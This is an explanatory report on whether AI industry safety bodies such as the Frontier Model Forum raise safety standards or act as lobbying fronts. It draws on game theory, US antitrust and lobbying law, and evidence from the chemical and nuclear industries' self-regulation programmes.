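# Do AI Industry Safety Bodies Raise Safety Standards or Serve as Lobbying Fronts?

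## What are industry safety bodies, and what is disputed about them?

An industry safety body is an organisation that AI developers have founded, fund or govern, and whose stated purpose is safer development. Its members are competitors, but they jointly pay for it to publish guidance on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, award research grants and pass warnings between companies. Supporters say these bodies raise safety standards across the industry. Critics think member companies mostly use them to gain goodwill and access to governments, for much less than a binding law would cost them.

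### The Frontier Model Forum and its neighbours

Most of the argument concerns the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which in 2024 described itself as the only industry-supported body devoted to the safety of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The FMF's executive director named the same six members to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*), and the news list on the FMF's *Publications* page shows no new members since Amazon and Meta. The six do not include Elon Musk's company xAI or any Chinese developer.

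Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). These are very small sums for companies of this size. Each member has one seat on the board, and four of the six people in those seats had job titles in policy or global affairs. The titles are weak evidence that the FMF is meant to influence governments, because one would also expect them in a body that mainly produces text that all six members' legal departments can accept.

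By the end of July 2026 the FMF had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. They cover biological risk, the security of AI agents and, above all, safety frameworks, among other subjects. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In March 2025 the FMF's members also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The FMF now runs the $12 million AI Safety Fund, to which the founding companies and philanthropies contributed. One of the fund's grants supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

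For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", so a model from a company some months behind the leaders can qualify. The Forum's definition at launch was stricter. It covered models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so read literally, it excluded every existing model.

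The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists entry requirements beyond capability. An applicant must already have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models. It must also support outside safety research, commit to at least three years of funding, and show that its internal reviews can delay or suspend a release.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit dating from 2016, is older than the FMF and has a broader membership that includes research institutes and civil-society groups as well as companies. In the FMF's founding announcement, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies named the Partnership among the existing efforts they hoped to build on. The difference in membership matters for the dispute because only developers sit on the FMF's board, so no outsider can vote against them there.

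It helps to distinguish safety bodies from trade associations and self-regulatory organisations (SROs). A trade association, such as a chamber of commerce, exists to promote its members' common business interests and lobbies for them openly. An SRO writes rules for its industry and punishes those who break them. FINRA, the SRO for American brokerage firms, can fine a broker or bar one from the business, and a government agency supervises it.

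The FMF has no comparable power. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called it "mostly symbolic" at its launch because no sanctions or fines backed its rules, and its membership criteria still set no penalty for a member that stops meeting them after joining. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of AI liability, grants that the FMF might develop into something like INPO, the self-regulator of the American nuclear power industry, but adds that it has "a very long way to go". Three FMF members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently want something closer to an SRO. According to press reports that Stan (2026) summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) modelled on FINRA but without government oversight.

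### Two senses of lobbying

The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, named after the paragraph of the US tax code that exempts business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such a body must work to improve business conditions in some line of business, and according to the IRS, the US tax authority, it may lobby as long as the lobbying is relevant to its purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2024) explains that trade associations may lobby without limit, whereas charities may lobby only to a limited extent.

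The FMF nonetheless states on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying", and Meserole told Congress that it has a policy against it. That policy is voluntary, as are the safety standards. If the board dropped it, the tax code would require the FMF to do little more than tell members what share of their dues went to lobbying, or pay a tax on that spending. The FMF's legal form is not evidence of bad faith, since it is the usual one for a body that companies fund and govern.

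Whether the FMF keeps its promise depends on what counts as lobbying. In the narrow sense, lobbying means the contacts with officials that firms must register under disclosure law. The U.S. *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a senior official or to Congress, on behalf of a client, about legislation, rules or other federal policy. It exempts, among other things, testimony to a congressional committee, published material, written comments in a public proceeding, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. Even someone who makes several lobbying contacts is not a lobbyist under the Act if lobbying takes up less than 20 percent of their time working for the client over three months.

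In the wide sense, lobbying is any attempt to influence public policy. Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School and has written a book on lobbying, used this sense in an interview with Fortune on the day the FMF launched. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, reported his view that nobody who approaches a policymaker is an altruist. Fagan still thought lawmakers would have to use the FMF's expertise, because developers know how they built their systems and regulators do not. In his view, lawmakers would need to be cautious and would bear the burden of preventing undue influence.

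The gap between the two senses is older than AI. A U.S. House of Representatives report on the bill that became the 1995 Act cited a 1991 government count, which found that almost 10,000 of the 13,500 people and organisations in a directory of Washington representatives had not registered under the law of the time. According to the House report, many who did what the public would call lobbying probably had no duty to register. The 1995 Act broadened the registration requirement but left the exceptions above.

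Whether the FMF lobbies therefore depends on the definition. Its comments to US agencies and testimony to Congress are lobbying in the wide sense, but the Act exempts these types of communication. The narrow sense is easier to verify because anyone can check a public register. The wide sense is closer to what critics worry about, but it also includes academics and campaign groups that respond to the same calls for comment. What a body asks for and who would gain from it therefore matter more than whether it lobbies in the wide sense.

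### What it means to raise standards

"Raising safety standards" is also ambiguous, because it can mean raising the average standard or the lowest one. Suppose that five frontier developers (companies whose models are at or near the most capable in use) score 9, 8, 6, 2 and 1 out of 10 for their safety practices. The three best form a safety body, and each improves by one point. The mean rises from 5.2 to 5.8, but the safety floor, the lowest standard among all frontier developers, is still 1.

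If the weakest developer improves by the same three points instead, the scores become 9, 8, 6, 2 and 4. The lowest score rises to 2, but the mean is again 5.8, so the mean alone cannot distinguish the two industries.

How much the weakest developer's standards matter depends on the harm. A person who wants an AI model's help in making a pathogen will look for the developer with the weakest safeguards, and near-perfect safeguards elsewhere won't stop them. For harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, the largest companies' practices may matter more than the weakest developer's. A body that improves only its members could then still do a lot of good, but it would not have raised standards at slower firms, as supporters often say it does.

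The developers that scored 2 and 1 are laggards, meaning frontier developers that adopt a safety practice well after the first movers, or not at all. An industry body has little direct power over them. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models in use, makes the general point that self-regulation can bind those who take part, but not a provider that stays out or someone who modifies a freely downloadable model. The FMF's entry criteria add to the difficulty, because a company that scored 1 would have to improve considerably on its own before it could apply.

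The FMF might raise safety standards indirectly, because companies may improve in order to join and outsiders can read and copy what it publishes. Meta is the nearest thing to a test of whether wanting to join makes a company improve. It was absent at the launch and joined ten months later. MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety* quotes Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, speaking at the time of "identifying and sharing best practices". Meta's admission shows that the FMF was open to a company with large resources and its own safety programme. But a statement made on the day of joining is poor evidence that Meta did anything differently, either to get in or because it had joined.

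### The two positions and the claims they rest on

The best case for these bodies does not depend on trusting the companies' motives. Developers see how their models fail before anyone else does. Legislatures are slow, and most have few people who could write a sound test for, say, biological risk. If engineers from six rival companies can agree on such a test, the companies can start using it before any law exists, and lawmakers can build on it later. The companies' leaders also do not reject regulation outright. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation in July 2026, and that the three agreed on independent testing.

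The best case against these bodies is that they may serve their members politically even if their guidance is sound and its writers are sincere. A voluntary standard is easy to sign and reinterpret, and its existence gives a hesitant legislator a reason to wait. Adopting voluntary measures to make a binding law less likely or weaker is called forestalling. Critics made this charge at once in July 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’*. If a law comes anyway, its drafters may borrow terms that the leading firms wrote and already meet. The result could be regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Published plans for regulation do not rebut this argument, because a company can want a law and still want it to be mild.

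Put like that, the positions are hard to test. They come apart into six claims that are easier to handle.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices spread from leading developers to laggards | Late adopters take up a practice soon after the body publishes on it, in similar terms | Laggards move only when a law or a large customer requires it, or never |
| Developers follow the practices they adopt | Outsiders can match tests and releases to the promises | Companies skip tests, publish late or rewrite a promise when it binds |
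| Governments learn from the body | Officials use technical information they could not easily get elsewhere | Officials learn as much from their own testing or from independent researchers |
| The body seeks policy favours | Its requests to governments mainly benefit its members | It supports duties that cost its members money or freedom |
| Voluntary standards delay binding law | Legislators drop or weaken a bill and cite the standards as a reason | Legislators turn the standards into legal duties |
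| The standards shut out rivals | Compliance costs fall hardest on small or new developers | Small developers are exempt, or comply without much trouble |

Supporters have more to prove than critics. They must show that safety practices spread across companies and that companies keep following them, since minimum standards do not rise if a lagging company publishes a safety framework and then ignores it. For critics, evidence that companies gained policy favours through these bodies would be a serious finding even if nobody had delayed a law or shut out a rival.

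Both readings can also be true at once, sometimes of the same document. In May 2025 the FMF published a brief on the point at which a model's biological capabilities should trigger further assessment or stronger safeguards. If members tested more carefully because of it, and a legislature later copied the threshold into a statute, the public would get a better test and the members would get a law requiring what they already do. Calling the FMF either a safety body or a lobbying front on that evidence would leave out one of those results. It would be more useful to ask how the copied threshold compares with the one an independent agency would have chosen.

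### The missing comparison

Behind all six claims lies the same obstacle. Nobody can observe the AI industry of these years without its safety bodies.

The FMF's founders also faced other pressures. In July 2023, days before the FMF's launch, the White House announced voluntary commitments by its four founders, Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). If Microsoft now tests a model more thoroughly than it did in 2023, the reason could be the FMF, the White House, or Microsoft's customers and lawyers.

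Comparing members with non-members does not solve this problem, because the FMF admits only companies that already have a safety record. In the example above, the three members averaged about 7.7 before the body did anything, and the other two companies averaged 1.5. Afterwards the gap was about 7.2 points, of which the body was responsible for one. The comparison can also understate the body's effect, because the FMF publishes its guidance and a non-member may improve by copying it, which would narrow the gap.

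Critics face the same difficulty when they claim that voluntary standards prevent new laws. A bill that fails while a voluntary standard is in place might have failed anyway because of partisan deadlock or lack of interest, and no one can show that it would have passed without the standard.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers can check whether companies adopted a practice before or after the body recommended it, and whether they borrowed its wording. They can also compare subjects the body worked on with subjects it left alone. Drafts and negotiating records sometimes show what companies asked for and what they got. Older industries such as chemicals and nuclear power offer more history to study, since their safety bodies have existed for decades and some had powers that others lacked. But chemical plants and nuclear reactors differ from AI models in ways that may weaken the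 comparison.

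## Why would competing developers hold each other to safety standards?

Developers that test their models less can release them sooner than rivals that test thoroughly. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) calls this a collective action problem. A company that invests more in safety loses customers, and may lose the investors who would have paid for its next model. Every company might prefer an industry in which everyone tests thoroughly, but each has a reason to test less.

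### A testing game

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each must decide whether to test it thoroughly first, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives their profits in invented units.

| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| **A skips tests** | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

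Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to test their models for safety. If B tests, A earns 6 by testing and 8 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 2 by testing and 4 by skipping. A earns 2 more by skipping either way, and B faces the same choice. So both skip and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test doesn't solve it, because each developer would still earn 2 more by breaking the promise.

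A penalty might deter firms from skipping. If an industry body catches a firm that skips with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *F*, the expected penalty is *pF*, which deters the firm only if it is greater than 2. If the body catches one offender in four, *F* must exceed 8, which is more than a firm earns in its best outcome. If it catches nine in ten, a sanction of 2.5 is enough. Because *p* and *F* are multiplied, the body needs both inspections and penalties to deter anyone.

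Firms can also hold each other to testing without fines if they expect to face each other again. Suppose each firm tests until it sees the other skip, then stops for good. A firm that skips gains 2 in this round but loses 2 in every later one, because it earns 4 instead of 6. Let *d* be the weight a firm gives the next round relative to this one. The later losses are worth 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + …, or 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 2 when *d* is 0.5 or more. Two firms can therefore sustain testing if each gives the next round at least half the weight of this one.

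This assumes that each firm sees what the other did. If a skipped test is discovered only with probability *p*, the condition becomes *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*), so with *p* at 0.25 the firms must value the next round at least 0.8 times as much as the current one. They must also care about later rounds, which a company has little reason to do if it expects its next model to decide the race. The punishment is also bad for the public, because it means a second firm stops testing.

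In practice, developers may have less temptation to cut testing than under these payoffs, or none, because some customers will pay more for a well-tested model. But the temptation is probably real. Thomas points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety commitment and cited its competitors, and to OpenAI, which shortened its testing before release.

### Shared reputation and the wish to look good

One reason for a firm to join a safety body is that an accident at one company can hurt the others. Barnett and King (2008) argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that firms in an industry share a reputation much as fishermen share a fishery. Outsiders can't easily tell careful firms from careless ones, so they judge them together. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, in which a drug recall by one company lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler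 recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

Governments also treat firms as a group. The US government could not establish which chemical companies had filled America's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the founding chairman of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, called each plant operator "a hostage of each other licensee".

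In the testing game, suppose that skipping tests adds a one-in-ten chance of an accident in which each firm loses 10. The firm that skips gains 2 and expects to lose 1, so it still skips. Its rival also expects to lose 1, however carefully it tests its own model. A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to police the other, but may not be enough to make it behave well itself. Barnett and King look for a solution in the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and groundwater. She found that users could protect a shared resource when they could negotiate rules, observe each other and enforce compliance.

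But the firms are protecting their reputation, and safer conduct is only one way to do that. Companies might also join a safety body to look better than they are. The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to bad publicity. According to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the firms hoped that dealing with safety and environmental concerns voluntarily would improve the industry's reputation. If nobody checks, a careless firm can benefit from that reputation without improving its own conduct.

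Membership without conditions may even attract careless firms in particular. Suppose membership is worth 3 to a careless firm, which outsiders would otherwise distrust, and 1 to a careful firm that already has a good name. If joining costs 2 and carries no conditions, only the careless firm joins. Economists call this adverse selection. Now suppose the body lowers its fee to 0.5 but admits only firms that test thoroughly. The careful firm already does, so it joins. The careless firm would have to spend another 4 on testing, so it stays out.

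Strict admission rules keep membership a reliable sign of safety, but they don't make the careless firm more careful. Admissions can raise the safety floor only if membership is worth more to that firm than the cost of improving, which is 4.5 here. Large customers could make it worth that much by requiring membership. A good reputation among policymakers probably wouldn't be enough, at least for a company that doesn't much care what they think.

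### What the Frontier Model Forum can do on paper

The game gives reason to check whether a safety body monitors its members and penalizes those that break its standards, for example by expelling them. It also matters whether the body publishes its findings, because customers and officials can punish a firm that the body won't. The body should cover all serious rivals, since a firm outside it can still gain by skipping safety measures.

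The Frontier Model Forum lists three mandates on its website, which cover best practices, safety research and information sharing, but not monitoring. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, and one company may learn something from this about how carefully another tests, but much less than it would from an inspection.

The FMF does better on publication. Members must publish guidelines to join, so outsiders can compare their promises with their conduct. But the FMF's mandates don't include reporting publicly on which members kept their promises, so outsiders have to do that themselves.

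The public membership criteria don't provide for expelling members, but the bylaws or a private agreement could. A secret expulsion rule might restrain members, but it would give customers and legislators no reason to trust membership as a sign of safety.

The FMF includes much of the US industry, but Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. Thomas sees it as the beginnings of a self-regulatory organisation that still lacks legal authority, mandatory membership and government oversight.

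On paper, the FMF has strict entry requirements but fairly weak controls on members once they join. The entry requirements make adverse selection less of a worry than it was for schemes open to a whole industry. After admission, the FMF has to rely on repeated dealings and shared reputation. Conditions for that are reasonable, since the members are few and have committed themselves for several years, but they lack a way to see each other's testing.

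In September 2026 two chief executives proposed plans that would each raise *p*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to companies, while Musk wanted rivals to test each other's models before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a duty to fix what the testers find. Her point is the multiplication problem again, since a high *p* achieves nothing when *F* is zero.

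OpenAI and Anthropic tried testing each other's models in 2025, but only publicly available ones. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, relayed a suggestion that antitrust concerns may hinder joint work on unreleased models.

### How antitrust law limits agreements among rivals

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Telling a rival about a security flaw should usually pass that test. An agreement between two developers not to release a model until both have finished testing is riskier, because competitors are agreeing to delay their products. Expelling a member from a safety body could also look like a boycott.

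Barnett and King observe that self-regulation tends to be loose because antitrust law often stops central industry bodies from controlling and punishing their members. Most of the powers that would make a safety body effective also expose its members to lawsuits.

Good intentions are not much of a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that a profession could restrain competition on the grounds that competition itself was unsafe.

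Companies also lack official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, criticized the lack of a replacement and asked for new guidance on AI safety. The agencies were working on an update by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). An article on the legal website Just Security argued that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms directly about security problems, and that small start-ups may find the legal reviews even harder.

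In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and describes several existing routes. It is hard to measure how much joint work antitrust law prevents, because a company that would rather not cooperate can use legal risk as an excuse.

### The bill, the waiver and the lawsuit

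By mid-2026, the debate had moved from sharing warnings to slowing AI development. Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, and in June *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

On 23 July, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would remove much of the legal risk by exempting two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance about certain serious risks, including help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over an AI system. They could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of models, provided they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

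*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The power to agree on delays goes well beyond that. The companies would have to notify the government but would not need its approval, although the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any part of the conduct with another purpose was insubstantial.

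Banks's office also said that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but in the text those prohibitions apply only to the clause on sharing information. The purpose test would presumably catch a price-fixing scheme disguised as a delay. It is less clear what would happen if companies in a slowdown jointly refused to deal with a developer that kept going. A slowdown might need that kind of pressure.

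The bill would let rivals inspect each other's models with less legal risk, because its permitted purposes include testing and "assistance" includes lending staff and software. It creates no penalty for companies that break their agreements, and it keeps the notices secret, so the public could not check what the companies had agreed. Senator Schiff's press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), names the FMF as one of the bodies through which companies could coordinate. Google endorsed the bill, but so did several safety groups. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of those groups, said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

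On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down together. He wrote that the government did not need to join their discussions but would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably that day.

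Six days later, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argued that the executives' statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make subscriptions worth less, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In a longer version of the story, Huamani (2026) added that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company choosing to do so on its own.

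That distinction is crucial in the testing game, because a firm that slows down alone earns 2. But the plaintiffs need to show an agreement, and they may struggle to, because several executives publicly endorsing a proposal on the same day may not amount to one.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had called it narrow. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks.

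The "moat" charge is plausible only for some versions of the plan. A slowdown that bound only the leading companies would let others catch up, but it would protect the leaders if its limits also applied to newcomers, or if companies used safety meetings to discuss prices and product plans. The scope of an exemption therefore matters more than whether the companies asked for one.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published their answers in November without names or a count, so the size of the majority is unknown. One expert noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing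 law.

Some of the experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Developers could request one for a specific testing agreement without waiting for Congress. A letter would not protect them from private lawsuits like the one the subscribers brought.

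## What did safety bodies achieve in other industries?

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is easier to judge than any AI safety body because researchers can compare members with non-members, before and after the programme began. Most chemical companies never joined; of roughly 1,500 firms in the best-known study, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly figures on toxic emissions from individual plants since 1987.

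The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code called for continuing cuts in waste and emissions, and a company could meet it by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results.

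### Members cut pollution no faster than other firms

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared emissions at 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated each plant's expected emissions from the size of its workforce and its branch of the industry. Plants that emitted more than expected scored worse. The adjustment matters because members were bigger than other firms and worked in dirtier branches.

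Members also had worse scores than similar firms to begin with, as one would expect from adverse selection. After 1990 their scores improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than those of non-members, on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it. That test is weak because few firms joined or left in those years, but neither test gave any sign that membership helped.

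Toxic emissions from the industry nonetheless fell by nearly half over the decade, and after 1990 the decline sped up among non-members rather than members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members treats one of the programme's benefits as evidence against it. But the EPA published its emissions figures, which might have had the same effect without any programme.

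Firms that expect trouble cutting emissions may also be more likely to join, which would bias a comparison of members with non-members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It used the circumstances of a company's other plants, on the reasoning that these can make the company more likely to join without affecting emissions at the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs Dow less, but the New Jersey clean-up doesn't reduce emissions at its plant in Louisiana.

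On this estimate, members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership set plants back by roughly four years. The earlier version, which covered fewer plants, found an increase of 7 to 9 percent, and only in some of its calculations. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version found that members reduced their pollution on average relative to non-members.

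King and Lenox argue that a safety programme could make a company dirtier because membership works like insurance. A company facing a negligence claim can reply that it followed accepted practice, and campaigners find it harder to tell a bad member from a good one. With less outside pressure, the company may put less effort into cutting emissions.

### Accidents may have fallen

The evidence on accidents is more favorable to Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 elsewhere, but they also differed in size and in the hazards they handled. After adjusting for these differences and for firms' reasons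 for joining, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced accidents at members' plants by 69 percent.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, breaks down the estimate, measured in accidents per 100 member plants a year.

| Type of accident | Without membership | With membership | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
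| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Process accidents, and accidents linked to breaches of the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

These numbers can't all be right. The accidents in the middle row make up 212 of the 304 in the data, so they can't happen more often than all accidents, but the model's estimate is 6.70 for the middle row and 4.31 for all accidents. The reduction in all accidents was significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient test, and the reduction in fatal accidents was not significant even at that level.

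Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, matching member plants with similar plants outside the programme. They estimated that membership reduced accidents by 0.66 per 100 plants. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, which implies that membership prevented a little under 30 percent of the accidents they would otherwise have had. This is easier to believe than 69 percent, although matching cannot correct for differences that the data do not record.

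If accidents did fall while pollution did not, the reason is probably financial. As Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out, an accident exposes a company to damages and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by being more careful. The programme encouraged this care by requiring chief executives to sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, and no law limited several of the pollutants, so a company that bought the equipment might see no financial return. By the same logic, AI developers should need little persuading to protect their models from theft, but much more to delay a profitable release.

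Even the benefit for accidents may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and other firms. They suggest that the programme may have worked mainly for its early members, or that other firms caught up.

### Outside auditors made little difference

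In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. The group tried again in 1998, two years after the association introduced peer reviews, and found only a quarter of the plants willing and able to share the information.

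From 2005, the association required members to have accredited outside auditors examine their headquarters and plants, and to renew the certificate every three years. Many proposals for AI also rely on independent audits.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at member plants with the change at other plants and found no discernible effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants, with the same result. A statistically insignificant estimate doesn't prove that the effect was zero, and neither study had more than six years of data after certification was introduced. Still, anyone who expects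 audits alone to improve conduct has to explain why they had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents.

Part of the answer is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study. No rule specified how clean the company had to be. The association could expel a company that broke the rules, but by 2000 it had never done so. In the terms of the testing game, the audits raised the chance of detection while the penalty stayed close to zero.

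By then the programme also had less to add. In 1988 government rules covered 13 percent of the activities it called for, and by 2002 75 percent.

### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Within a year, every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined. INPO's members control it as fully as AI developers control the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). In 2007 its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that oversees American reactors.

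INPO differs from Responsible Care mainly in its inspections. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the inspections worked at the time. A team of about 20 people examined each site every two years. A third were INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched staff at work and in simulator exercises.

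INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected utilities' insurance premiums. The industry's mutual insurer could read them at INPO's office, and it charged well-run sites less. It required every customer to belong to INPO or arrange equally strict oversight, and no utility had ever tried to leave INPO. The public never saw the grades, but INPO met the NRC four times a year and told the agency when it found serious problems at a plant.

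All this costs far more than writing guidance. In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, which was over 30 times the FMF's revenue in 2025. INPO could also match industry salaries for its experts, which government agencies usually cannot do.

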